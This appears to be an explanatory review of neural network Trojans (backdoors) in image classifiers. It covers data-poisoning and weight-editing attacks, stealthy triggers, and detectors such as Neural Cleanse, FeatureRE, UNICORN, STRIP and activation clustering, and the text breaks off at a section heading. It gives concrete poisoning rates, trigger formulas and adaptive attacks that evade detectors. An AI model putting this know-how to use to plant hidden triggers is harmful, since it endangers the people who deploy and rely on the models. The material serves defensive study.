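# Open research challenges in neural network Trojans: stealth, detection, transfer and deployment

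## What a neural network Trojan is and how attacks and detectors are judged

A neural network Trojan is hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in a machine-learning model. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an output the attacker chose when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Researchers also call this a backdoor. The usual example is a road-sign classifier that recognises ordinary stop signs correctly but labels a stop sign with a yellow sticker on it as a speed-limit sign.

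The name "Trojan" comes from conventional computer security. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) compares neural network Trojans with programs that run in the background of an infected computer while the machine keeps working as its owner expects. The comparison is limited because an analyst can read a conventional program's instructions but can't simply read a rule off a neural network's numerical weights. An ordinary image classifier has millions of these weights, and a large language model has billions.

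Trojans are a practical worry because few people build a model entirely by themselves. Training is expensive, so users pay a cloud service to do it or adapt a model they download, and they often collect training data from sources they do not control. An outsider can insert a Trojan through any of these routes. Most research concerns image classifiers, and the standard definitions come from that work, although attacks also exist on speech recognition, reinforcement learning and language models.

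In a Trojan attack, the attacker creates a weakness in the model and can pick the trigger freely. An adversarial example is an input altered to exploit a weakness that an honestly trained model already has, so the attacker has to search for that weakness. Trojans also differ from ordinary data poisoning, which makes a model worse in general and so tends to show up as soon as the user tests it.

### Formal definition

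Let *f* be the model, *x* a clean input, *y* its correct label and *T* a function that adds the trigger. The attacker wants a particular output *t*, the target class. An ideal Trojaned model then satisfies

f(x) = y and f(T(x)) = t.

*Deep Learning Backdoors* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) defines a Trojan slightly differently, comparing the Trojaned model with a benign model instead of with the correct labels. The two models must agree on every input without a trigger, so the Trojaned model must also repeat the benign model's mistakes. Real models meet neither definition exactly, so a cryptographic version by Adi and colleagues, quoted in the same chapter, allows a small probability of error ε on both clean and triggered inputs.

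For a patch trigger, *T* has a simple form. The attacker chooses a pattern *p* and a mask *m*, which is 1 at the pixels the patch covers and 0 everywhere else, and computes

T(x) = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Outside the mask the image stays as it was, and inside it the pattern replaces the image. Other triggers warp the whole picture or apply a colour filter to it. A static trigger is the same for every input, while a dynamic one varies from input to input.

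The single target class *t* is a simplification too. Some Trojans respond to the trigger only on images from one source class, and others map each class to a different wrong label. Li and colleagues note that a Trojan restricted to one source class can evade detectors designed on the assumption that the trigger works on every image.

### Measuring an attack

Four quantities appear in nearly every paper. The poisoning rate is M/N, where M is the number of training examples the attacker has altered and N is the size of the training set. Benign accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output. The fourth quantity is the accuracy of a clean model with the same architecture, which provides a baseline for benign accuracy.

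A Trojan attack can succeed with very few poisoned images and no loss of accuracy on clean ones. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, trained a ResNet18, a common image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They added a small patch to 0.3% of the training images (150) and gave those images the label of the target class. The attack success rate was 100%, and benign accuracy was 94.7%, the same as for the network they trained on clean data. Raising the poisoning rate to 5% (2,500 images) did not improve the attack success rate and lowered benign accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

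The 150 images suffice because the patch is the one feature they all share and it always coincides with the target label, so a network that learns to rely on it reduces its training error. No clean image contains the patch, so nothing in the rest of the training set contradicts this association. The usual acceptance test, which measures accuracy on held-out clean images, cannot detect the Trojan because it never shows the model a trigger. In this case the two models score identically.

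The same patch attack at the same poisoning rate had a success rate of only 86.7% on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs. Clean-label attacks, in which the altered examples keep their correct labels, are harder to carry out because the attacker can alter only images that already belong to the target class. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, this caps the poisoning rate at 1%. Narcissus, a clean-label attack, succeeded on 98.9% of triggered CIFAR-10 images at 0.3% poisoning but on only 13.6% of triggered Imagenette images.

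An attack's measured success also depends on chance in training. When Tajalli and colleagues retrained an image-warping attack called WaNet with different random seeds, its success rate ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%. A single run is therefore weak evidence about an attack, and it can make the attack look stealthier than it is. The researchers looked for footprints, meaning measurable differences between clean and Trojaned behaviour, and a Trojan that never properly took hold leaves a small footprint because there is little to find. Claims of stealth should therefore be reported with the attack's success rate.

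### The first attacks and what the attacker controls

The field dates from 2017, when Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg described in *BadNets* a user who hires someone else to train a network. The user specifies the architecture, gets the weights back, and accepts them if accuracy on a private validation set is high enough. The attacker may do anything during training except change the architecture, so the part that recognises the trigger has to fit inside the network the user specified.

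Gu and colleagues first tried this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. They ran all 90 combinations of true digit and false digit. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of triggered images failed to produce the attacker's digit. They then used photographs of American traffic signs, with a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower as triggers. For each trigger, the network classified more than 90% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. It also misclassified a real stop sign with a Post-it note on it.

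BadNets describes the accuracy of its backdoored models on clean signs as comparable to that of the model without a backdoor. Average accuracy was close, at 89.3% with the yellow square trigger against 90.0% without a backdoor. But accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the target class, fell from 88.3% to 82.9% with the yellow square and to 76.3% with the bomb. A careful user might have noticed a problem, but not its cause.

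Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed a much weaker attacker, who could only add examples to somebody else's training data. They still reported success rates above 90%, showed that physical objects could serve as triggers, and found none of the defences they tried effective. According to Li and colleagues, five poisoned images in a training set of 600,000 were enough when the trigger was one particular face, and about fifty (less than 0.01% of the set) were enough when it was a pattern such as a pair of glasses.

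The remaining early landmark is the Trojaning attack that Liu and colleagues presented in 2018. The attacker has a trained model but not its original training data. According to Li and colleagues, the attacker reconstructs substitute data from the model, designs a trigger that strongly activates selected internal neurons, and retrains the model so that activating those neurons leads it to predict the target class.

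Together, these papers set out the kinds of attacker access that later work still uses. Of the ten attacks that Tajalli and colleagues compare, five require only poisoning part of the training data, four also require control of the training process, and one, DFBA, modifies a trained model without using any training data. The access an attack requires helps determine who could carry it out. A contributor to a public dataset can alter data, a training service controls the whole process, and anyone who uploads models to a repository can edit their trained weights.

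The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. The attacker in the BadNets paper runs the training but attacks by poisoning data. Tajalli and colleagues therefore class it as a data attack, while Li and colleagues class it under full access to the model and training set. Li and colleagues also describe an attacker who adds a malicious objective to a shared code library without touching the victim's data, and another who overwrites a model's weights in the memory of a running computer. Jin and colleagues add a category for Trojans that depend on hardware, such as the chips that accelerate a network.

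### What a detector does and what its user needs

"Detecting a Trojan" can refer to rather different jobs, and a method for one may be useless for another.

Scanning a model means deciding whether a finished network contains a Trojan before anyone deploys it. The defender needs the weights, or at least the ability to send inputs to the model and see the outputs, and usually some clean data. In *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) call a trusted set of clean examples a standard assumption in the literature. The number of examples needed varies a lot. Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small input change that would act as a trigger, needs many clean inputs, according to Li and colleagues, whereas ABS, which varies the activation of one neuron at a time and observes the output, needs few or none. Some scanners also need a reference model, a network that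 the defender knows is clean.

Filtering training data means finding the poisoned examples and removing them. The defender needs the training set and, for many methods, a model trained on it, because those methods detect poisoned examples by how the model represents them internally. Someone who has downloaded a finished network has no training set to filter. Filtering also does not help against an attacker who edits weights directly, since there may be no poisoned examples to find.

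Input screening happens while the model is in use. The defender must be able to see each input as it arrives, query the model and decide quickly. STRIP, an early screening method, overlays clean images on the incoming image and checks whether the prediction changes. Predictions vary for an ordinary image but tend to stay at the target class for a triggered one. The method needs only the model's outputs and a stock of clean images, but it fails when the trigger overlaps the main object, because the overlay then alters the trigger too. An advantage of screening over scanning is that the defender has the real trigger at the moment of attack and does not have to guess it.

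Research effort is uneven across these situations. Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed work on a model after training, 33% change the training process, and fewer than 5% act before training. Abad and colleagues think this neglects the stages at which a defence could be more effective, since a defender who receives a finished model must assume that the attack has already succeeded. Their criticism is fair for the field as a whole, but it does little to help users who only see the finished model.

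A detector can miss a Trojan or flag something clean, so both error rates are needed to judge it. For STRIP, Jin and colleagues list a false acceptance rate of 0.46% (triggered inputs that get through) and a false rejection rate of 1% (clean inputs that are rejected). At the latter rate, a service that handles a million clean inputs a day would reject 10,000 of them, and whether that is tolerable depends on what the service does. Abad and colleagues found that papers often report too little about how a defence behaves when there is no attack.

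The published figures are also hard to compare. Jin and colleagues collect detection results in a table of 22 entries. Some are plain percentages, some are F1 scores (which combine missed cases and false alarms), and some are pairs of error rates. Five entries, including the one for Neural Cleanse, list the detection capability as "not mentioned".

Evaluation also depends on what the evaluator knows. A researcher studying an attack has the trigger and the list of poisoned examples, but a defender normally has neither. For this reason, Tajalli and colleagues state that their footprint measurements are not detection methods. Only one of the measurements, an upper limit on how strongly each channel of the network can amplify a signal, can be computed from the model's weights alone. A Trojan that leaves a large footprint in a laboratory comparison may therefore still be hard to find for someone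 who has only the downloaded model.

### The open problems of 2020 and 2024

Surveys of the field usually end with a list of unsolved problems, and the older lists mainly record what looked difficult at the time. Li and colleagues listed five in 2020, the first of which was fair comparison, because experimental settings varied so much between studies that results could not be compared directly. They cited TrojAI, a programme and competition that the American research agency IARPA had recently launched, as a step towards standard tests.

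Another criterion was whether a Trojan survived fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a new task. Fine-tuning could disable a Trojan after changing only a few layers, which the chapter treats as a limitation for attackers. The early evidence was mixed. When Gu and colleagues retrained their Trojaned sign classifier on Swedish road signs, its accuracy on triggered images was 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for a network derived from an honest model. Part of the Trojan had survived, but it was much weaker than the original.

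The chapter also observed that no attack had properly combined an invisible trigger with correct labels. Existing attacks either hid the trigger but left a visibly wrong label, or kept the label correct but used a noticeable trigger. Later work has made some progress. Grond, a clean-label attack that aims for an imperceptible trigger, reached 92.9% success on CIFAR-10 in Tajalli and colleagues' tests, but the attacker has to control the training process as well as the data.

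The list also included planting a Trojan by editing weights, without any clean training data. Of the five, attackers have most clearly addressed this one since. DFBA does this and had a 100% success rate on all four datasets in the same tests, but it reduced benign accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 59.2% to 56.0%.

The final item was adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the detector they will face. Li and colleagues complained that papers discussed these attacks only superficially. Five years later, Abad and colleagues found that researchers almost never tested defences against them. They also found that differences in method still made it nearly impossible to compare defences and work out which one to use.

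Jin and colleagues' 2024 list has a different emphasis. It begins with the need for explanation, because researchers could not fully say why networks accept Trojans. It also mentions poor transfer across models, but ties this to attacks that rely on hardware accelerators, parts of which an attacker cannot alter. (Elsewhere, the survey describes Trojans planted through training data as transferring weakly between datasets.) To make triggers harder to see, the survey suggests that future research split them into scattered parts. It describes most detection methods as passive and calls for detectors that work without access to a model's weights, because most users do not have that access.

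The same survey notes that most of the attacks it covers belong to a "laboratory" environment of typical vision tasks and standard datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR. The following year, Abad and colleagues found much the same for defences. More than 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a far larger and harder collection of photographs. When they reran a selection of these defences on more difficult data and against stealthier attacks, the defences performed well below the original papers' claims.

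## Triggers hidden in the input and the detectors that search for them

The patch that Gu and colleagues used in 2017 is easy to find. It stands out from its surroundings, covers the same pixels in every triggered image, and appears in the training set on images with the wrong label. Later attacks remove these clues, usually one at a time, but each removal leaves some other trace or puts the attacker at some disadvantage.

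### From patches to warps and colour changes

An early way to hide a trigger was to blend a second image into the whole picture at low opacity, instead of covering part of it with a patch. On CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues found that a patch changed a single colour value by up to 81% of the full range, and a blended image by up to 19%. With blending, no pixel stands out, but the overlay is the same in every triggered image, so averaging many of them would reveal it.

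*WaNet* (2021), by Nguyen and Tran, replaces the overlay with a warp that shifts parts of the picture by small distances along a smooth field. They found that people are poor at noticing the warp, while networks recognise it easily. The pixel changes depend on the picture, so triggered images share no fixed pattern, but a statistical trace remains. Some of their networks reached high accuracy and high attack success but had learned pixel-level artefacts instead of the warp.

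BppAttack (2022) reduces the number of colour levels in an image, moving each colour value to a nearby permitted one while leaving shapes and edges in place. On CIFAR-100, Tajalli and colleagues measured a maximum change of 0.0196 of the full range, or five steps on the usual 0–255 scale. The remaining signal is statistical, because the image has fewer distinct colour values than an ordinary photograph.

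Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Stealthy Low-frequency Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, created a trigger by filtering out an image's finest detail. They argue that patches, blends and artificial reflections are easy to detect because they all add a disturbance to the image. Their attack succeeded on more than 97% of triggered images on each of four datasets. A defender who examined a triggered image's spatial frequencies would still find the highest ones missing.

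Faint triggers are harder for a network to learn. In tests by Tajalli and colleagues, BppAttack succeeded on 99.8% of triggered images when 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set was poisoned, but on 69.5% when 2% was poisoned. At 0.3%, it succeeded on only 4.7% of triggered images on Tiny ImageNet and 1.0% on Imagenette, where a plain patch still worked on most images. An attacker who wants an invisible trigger may therefore have to poison more of the training set, which gives anyone who filters that data more poisoned examples to find.

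All these triggers apply one fixed rule to every image. Sample-specific attacks, such as the input-aware dynamic attack and ISSBA, use a generative network to compute a different trigger for each image. Comparing triggered images then no longer reveals a shared pattern, and a pattern copied from one image may not work on another. The model's internal response to the triggers is still similar across images, and some later detectors rely on this similarity.

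Clean-label attacks keep the correct labels on poisoned images, so a person who reviews the training set sees a dog labelled "dog" and has no reason to object. But the network can learn the class from the dog instead of the trigger, so the trigger has to be a strong feature in its own right. Tajalli and colleagues compared ten attacks and found that, averaged over their input measures, BppAttack changed the image least and Narcissus, a clean-label attack, changed it most. The need for a strong trigger probably explains the result for Narcissus.

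### Measuring what is invisible

Researchers usually support a claim that a trigger is invisible by measuring the distance between the clean and triggered images. The simplest distances use colour values, which here run from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 in total. The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes to these values, and the ℓ∞ distance is the largest single change. Perceptual measures are meant to match human vision more closely. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure region by region and equals 1 for identical images.

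Tajalli and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10 show how much the choice matters:

| Trigger | ℓ1 | ℓ∞ | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 13.2 | 0.811 | 0.956 |
| DFBA (patch) | 13.5 | 0.844 | 0.992 |
| Blend (overlay) | 230 | 0.191 | 0.784 |
| WaNet (warp) | 46.5 | 0.173 | 0.978 |
| Grond (optimised pattern) | 87.6 | 0.035 | 0.934 |
| Narcissus, in training | 188 | 0.063 | 0.818 |
| Narcissus, at use | 542 | 0.188 | 0.532 |

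Of the triggers in the table, the two patches have the smallest ℓ1 distance because they leave nearly all of the image unchanged, but the largest ℓ∞ distance because they change a few pixels almost completely. A warp or an overlay makes small changes across the whole image, so its ℓ1 distance is larger and its ℓ∞ distance is smaller. Triggers with similar ℓ∞ distances can still differ widely in SSIM. WaNet, Blend and Narcissus at inference have nearly the same ℓ∞ distance, but their SSIM ranges from 0.978 down to 0.532.

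Perceptual measures also do not settle whether people can see a trigger. SSIM rates images with the DFBA patch as closer to the originals than images with the WaNet warp, although Nguyen and Tran chose warping because people overlook it but quickly notice an odd patch. This happens because SSIM averages over the whole image, and a small patch leaves most regions unchanged. Tajalli and colleagues acknowledge that such measures approximate human perception imperfectly, so a claim that people cannot see a trigger needs to be tested with people.

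Image size also affects mean squared error. The DFBA patch has a fixed size, so its mean squared error is six times smaller on Imagenette, where images are 80 × 80 pixels, than on CIFAR-10, although the attack is no more subtle in any useful sense. Comparing papers that use different image sizes can therefore mislead.

The two rows for Narcissus differ because the attacker uses a fainter trigger in training than at use, when the largest change is three times as great. Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend, two attacks that aim to make triggered images look ordinary inside the network, also use a fainter trigger in training. For Adap-Patch, the ℓ1 distance rises from 22.5 in training to 74.1 at use. The poisoned examples have to get past anyone who inspects the dataset, and they only need to teach the network an association. At use, the attacker wants that association to work every time, and a stronger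 trigger produces a stronger response. The training distance therefore describes the change a data reviewer would have to notice, but a paper that reports only that distance understates the change an input filter would have to detect.

### Neural Cleanse: searching for the smallest trigger

A defender who has only the finished model cannot measure any of these distances, since they require the trigger. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) proposed reconstructing the trigger from the model itself, an approach known as trigger inversion. In a clean model, images from every other class must change a lot before the model puts them in class *t*. If a Trojan lets a patch of 16 pixels send every image to *t*, the smallest sufficient change for *t* is at most 16 pixels, while the other classes still require large changes.

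The method treats each class in turn as a possible target. It looks for a mask *m* and a pattern Δ that turn a clean image *x* into

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ Δ,

the same formula as for a patch trigger, except that the mask may take any value between 0 and 1. With continuous values, gradient descent can adjust the mask a little at a time. For a candidate class *t*, the search minimises over *m* and Δ, on a set of clean images,

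ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|.

The first term is the classification loss, which is small when the model assigns the altered images to *t*. The second is the sum of the mask's values, weighted by λ. Without this second term, the search could cover the whole image with a picture of class *t*, which would work on any model and so would not be evidence of a Trojan. Wang, Yao and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images are still classified as *t* once altered.

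After one search per class, the defender has a list of mask sizes and asks whether one of them is abnormally small. Let *s* be the size of a class's mask and *M* the median of all the sizes. The median absolute deviation, or MAD, is the median of the distances |s − M|, and the anomaly index of a class is

|s − M| / (1.4826 × MAD).

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

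Suppose a ten-class model produces masks of size 15, 50, 55, 56, 60, 60, 64, 65, 66 and 70. The median is 60 and the MAD is 5, so the denominator is 1.4826 × 5 ≈ 7.4. The class at 15 lies 45 below the median and scores about 6.1, so the method flags it. The class at 50 scores about 1.3 and passes. The method would flag any mask smaller than about 45. With the mean and standard deviation instead, the class at 15 would lie only 2.8 deviations from the mean, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation but barely changes the median or the MAD.

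Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six Trojaned models, four with BadNets patches and two from the 2018 Trojaning attack. All six had an anomaly index above 3, while the six matching clean models stayed below 2. For the BadNets models, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the right place, though it was often smaller than the original (a mask size of 12 instead of 16 on handwritten digits). For the other two, it appeared elsewhere in the image and was less than a fifth of the original size. It still activated the Trojan, so inversion can correctly flag a Trojaned model without recovering the attacker's trigger.

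The threshold is less reliable than these results suggest. Wang, Yao and colleagues misread an index above 2 as a probability of more than 95% that the class is an outlier. The 95% means only that about 5% of normally distributed values lie that far from the middle, half of them on the low side. If the mask sizes of clean models were normally distributed, about one clean ten-class model in five would have at least one class flagged by chance. On a Trojaned face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, the method flagged the target and 23 classes that were not targets. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) reports that the threshold of 2 sometimes led to very high false positive rates and calls the choice of threshold somewhat arbitrary.

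Running time grows with the number of classes. Searching the face-recognition model took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total, on one graphics processor. Stopping most searches early and finishing only the suspicious ones cut the total to 1.3 hours.

### Where its assumptions fail

Neural Cleanse sometimes reconstructs a working trigger but does not flag it when it compares trigger sizes. It can also fail because no mask and pattern can represent the trigger.

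Large triggers cause the first kind of failure. On 32 × 32 pixel images of German traffic signs, Wang, Yao and colleagues found that the target class could no longer be distinguished from the others once the patch grew beyond 14 × 14. The largest trigger the method can detect depends on the size of the clean classes' masks. It still detected patches covering 39% of the image on the face-recognition model, but only up to 18% on handwritten digits. They expected people to notice such large patches, but a large mask need not be conspicuous. An overlay at 10% opacity on every pixel of a 32 × 32 image has a mask size of about 102, compared with 16 for a plainly visible solid 4 × 4 patch. *Pick your Poison* (2023) makes the same point about triggers that imitate natural reflections. Images with these triggers look similar to the originals, but the triggers have a large ℓ1 norm, so Neural Cleanse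 can reconstruct one and still classify the model as clean.

The comparison also assumes that few classes are targets. If many are, small masks are normal and none is an outlier. With more than eight of the 43 traffic-sign classes infected, detection became very difficult. The search still found the correct trigger for each infected class, so a cautious defender could inspect the reconstructed patterns directly. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) tested triggers aimed at many target classes on CIFAR-10. The highest index was 1.65, compared with 1.32 for a clean model and 0.81 for a variant with a single target class. All three are below the threshold, and the single-target variant appears less suspicious than the clean model.

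A third assumption is that the trigger works on pictures from every other class. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) calls this a critical limitation, although Neural Cleanse did detect the paper's own triggers that worked on all classes. Wang, Yao and colleagues propose searching each pair of source and target class separately. This worked in a test on handwritten digits, but for 43 traffic signs it requires 1,806 searches instead of 43.

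Warps, filters and sample-specific triggers cause the second kind of failure. They change each picture differently, so a single fixed mask and pattern cannot reproduce their effect. The search may then return a large, useless mask and pattern, and the infected class looks like any other.

Detectors can also find triggers in clean models. *Pick your Poison* shows that Neural Cleanse reconstructed a nearly perfect trigger for a CIFAR-10 class that had not been poisoned. The pattern resembled an aeroplane, and it made the model predict "aeroplane". A weakness like this, which a model learns from ordinary data, is called a natural Trojan. The limit on mask size keeps most natural Trojans from raising an alarm, so relaxing it to catch larger or more complicated triggers risks flagging clean models.

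### Wider searches: FeatureRE and UNICORN

In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) at Rutgers University moved part of the search inside the network. They observed that a trigger has to work whatever else the image contains, so the features that represent it must override the others. In six kinds of Trojaned network, they found that most triggered images had similar values on the features most closely tied to the Trojan, while clean images did not. This held for warps and input-aware triggers as well as patches.

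FeatureRE splits the network at its last convolutional layer into a part that turns an image into features and a part that turns features into a class. It then trains a separate image-to-image network to alter clean images, and looks for a small set of features, about 5% of the total, that take nearly the same values on all the altered images. To keep this search from succeeding trivially, FeatureRE limits how far the altered images can differ from the originals and how much the shared feature values can vary. If copying those values into the features of other clean images sends more than 80% of those images to one class, FeatureRE reports a Trojan.

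The 80% rule tests whether each reconstructed trigger works, so it can detect a Trojan that doesn't make one class an outlier. FeatureRE detected nine of ten models in which every class had its own wrong target. On CIFAR-10, with 20 Trojaned and 20 clean models per attack, it classified 98% of the models correctly for patches, 93% for WaNet and 95% for input-aware triggers. Four earlier inversion methods scored between 50% and 58% on the input-aware models, where guessing would give 50%. FeatureRE's accuracy was 85% for a clean-label attack and 90% for ISSBA, but these figures come from only 20 and 10 models, respectively. When a detector finds nine of ten Trojaned models, its true detection rate could be anywhere from roughly 60% to 98%.

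FeatureRE's wider search takes more computation because it trains a network for each pair of source and target class, with 90 pairs for CIFAR-10 and 39,800 for a dataset with 200 classes. It also needs about ten clean images per class, and its accuracy dropped considerably with fewer. Allowing larger changes to the image let it catch all 20 Trojaned models instead of 19, but false alarms rose from one to three out of 20.

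Wang, Mei and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which trains the model to mix Trojan features with ordinary ones. It reduced FeatureRE's detection accuracy to 65%, but the model's benign accuracy was 87.4%, compared with 94.3% for an ordinary patch attack. A user who knows what accuracy to expect would have reason to suspect a Trojan, though not proof of one. This result comes from one attack on one dataset, so it doesn't show that evading FeatureRE always lowers benign accuracy that much.

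The following year the same group made the shape of the trigger part of the search. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, define a triggered image as

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) ⊙ φ(x) + m ⊙ t),

where φ translates the image into some other representation, φ⁻¹ translates it back, and *t* here stands for the trigger pattern. If φ leaves the image unchanged, this is the Neural Cleanse formula. With other choices, a trigger that looks different on every picture can become a fixed mask and pattern. Liu and colleagues' filter is a simple example. In pixels its effect depends on the picture, but if φ converts the image into spatial frequencies, the trigger always sets the same high frequencies to zero. The mask would cover a large share of the frequencies, though, so a limit on mask size could still get in the way.

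UNICORN is not given φ, so it trains one neural network to approximate φ and another to approximate its inverse while it searches for the mask and pattern. Other constraints require the two networks to undo each other, the mask to be small and the triggered image to have a high SSIM with the original. Another constraint, based on the earlier observation about features, requires the trigger's features to produce the target class even when combined with features from unrelated clean images. Wang, Mei and colleagues explain that without this constraint, the search would return general transformations unrelated to the planted Trojan.

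The tests covered eight attacks, including patches, blends, photographic filters, WaNet and BppAttack. The reconstructed triggers succeeded on 95.60% of images on average, which the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cites as evidence of a robust defence. The figure shows that one formula can represent very different triggers. It is weaker evidence about detection, because it measures how well reconstructed triggers work on Trojaned models, and the aeroplane case shows that a clean class can also yield a trigger that works almost perfectly. The similarity constraint, which requires a close resemblance to the clean image, may also exclude the trigger the attacker actually uses. Narcissus, for example, has an SSIM of only 0.532 when the attack is carried out.

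### STRIP: testing the input instead of the model

STRIP, the screening method that overlays clean images on each incoming picture, needs no search for the trigger. To measure how settled the model's predictions are, it computes the entropy of the predicted probabilities for each mixture,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of class *i*, and averages over the mixtures. Entropy is high when the model is undecided and low when it is sure. With ten classes, a prediction spread evenly over all of them has an entropy of 3.32 bits, while one with 99% on a single class and the rest spread evenly has about 0.11 bits.

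STRIP overlays other pictures on an input and rejects the input if the average entropy of the model's predictions falls below a threshold. The defender can set this threshold by running the test on clean pictures. Triggered pictures tend to have a low average because a trigger that overrides everything else in a picture also overrides an overlay.

This only works if the trigger survives the mixing. In their FeatureRE paper, Wang, Mei and colleagues list three kinds that may not: triggers that overlap the main object, triggers near the centre of the image, and triggers that transform the whole image. Mixing a warped image with an unwarped one weakens the warp. Mixing also disrupts Liu and colleagues' filter, because the overlay restores the fine detail whose absence was the trigger. The model then treats the mixture like any other confusing image, and the entropy of its output looks normal.

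STRIP also slows every prediction, because the model must first classify a batch of mixtures. Wang, Mei and colleagues regard this delay as a serious drawback. It may be too long for a service that must respond immediately, whereas a scan runs only once, before deployment.

### Proposed directions

The most developed proposal is to use searches that are not limited to one trigger shape, and FeatureRE and UNICORN show that this is feasible for image classifiers. Researchers don't yet know how broad a search can become before it finds a working "trigger" in most clean models. To find out, they need to run the same search on many clean models trained in different ways and report the false alarm rate alongside the detection rate.

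Even when the trigger is reconstructed correctly, a decision rule that uses a fixed threshold on mask size fails if there are several targets or one large trigger. *Pick your Poison* therefore proposes a calibrated version of trigger inversion. For Trojans restricted to certain source classes, Wang, Yao and colleagues suggest a divide-and-conquer search that would multiply the computation Neural Cleanse needs by log N instead of N, where N is the number of classes, but they left its evaluation to future work.

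Tajalli and colleagues recommend that papers report pixel-level and perceptual distances, the image size, and whether the distances were measured for the trigger used in training or the one used at inference. This would take little effort and make claims of invisibility comparable, but it would not replace tests with human viewers.

Researchers in the TrojAI programme studied why trigger inversion works in a project called GRASP. They found that a Trojaned model's output often changes little around inputs that carry the trigger, so nearby inputs also activate the Trojan and gradient descent can find one of them. Similarly, in Liu and colleagues' filter attack, filters close to the chosen strength also activated the Trojan. They then trained the model to respond only to the exact strength, which made the attack more precise but slightly lowered its success rate. If attackers can generally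 narrow the response in this way, gradient-based searches would have much less to guide them. Researchers have yet to establish how narrow the response can become before the Trojan stops working reliably.

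## Trojans hidden in internal representations and the detectors that look for separate clusters

A defender using trigger inversion has to guess the trigger from the trained model. A defender who also has the training data can instead examine the features, or latent representation, that the network computes for each training example. This representation is a list of 64 numbers in ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, and 1,280 numbers in MobileNet-V2, a network designed for phones.

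Latent separability is the assumption that, among the training examples labelled with the target class, the clean and poisoned ones form two distinct groups in the network's internal features, while every other class forms only one. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, give two possible reasons for this separation. To move a picture of a stop sign into the speed-limit class, the trigger has to outweigh everything that marks the picture as a stop sign, so the network learns an unusually strong response to the trigger. The network may also learn the trigger as a separate shortcut that has little to do with how it recognises ordinary speed-limit signs.

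A third reason is that mislabelled pictures keep some features of their original class. This can't apply to clean-label attacks, whose poisoned pictures already belong to the target class. Qi and colleagues still measured a clear separation for one such attack, which suggests that the trigger's signal alone is often enough to produce it.

### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) used this separation to filter training data without any trusted examples. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and records the last hidden layer's output for each example. For each class, the defender compresses these outputs to about ten dimensions, because distances are less informative when there are very many dimensions. The defender then splits them into two groups with k-means, which assigns each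 point to the nearer of two centres and adjusts the centres until the groups stop changing.

K-means splits even a clean class into two groups, so the defender has to interpret the split. The simplest way is to compare the groups' sizes. When 15% of a class was poisoned, the groups usually contained about 85% and 15% of the examples, whereas clean classes split more evenly. However, two clean classes split 70/30. Qi and colleagues later removed any group smaller than 35% of its class, which would have deleted 30% of the examples in each of those clean classes.

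Another test uses the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. A score near 1 means the groups are well separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap. Clean classes scored at most 0.11, and most poisoned classes scored at least 0.15. But a class of warning signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison, so no threshold could have classified every case correctly.

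Chen and colleagues preferred a slower test, in which the defender retrains the network without the suspect group and then uses the new network to classify that group. The new network mostly assigns clean examples their given label and poisoned examples the class they came from. This test distinguished all ten poisoned classes from their clean versions.

Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of each class in a set of handwritten digits. Clustering the network's internal representations identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. The method also worked when they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, which could have split by digit instead. But these tests poisoned a large share of a class, from 10% to 33%. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that examples with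 subtle triggers, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10, do not separate well from clean ones.

Natural Trojans are also a problem for the method. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that silhouette scores for sets containing examples of such Trojans overlapped with scores for entirely clean sets, and that many clean sets scored higher.

### Spectral signatures

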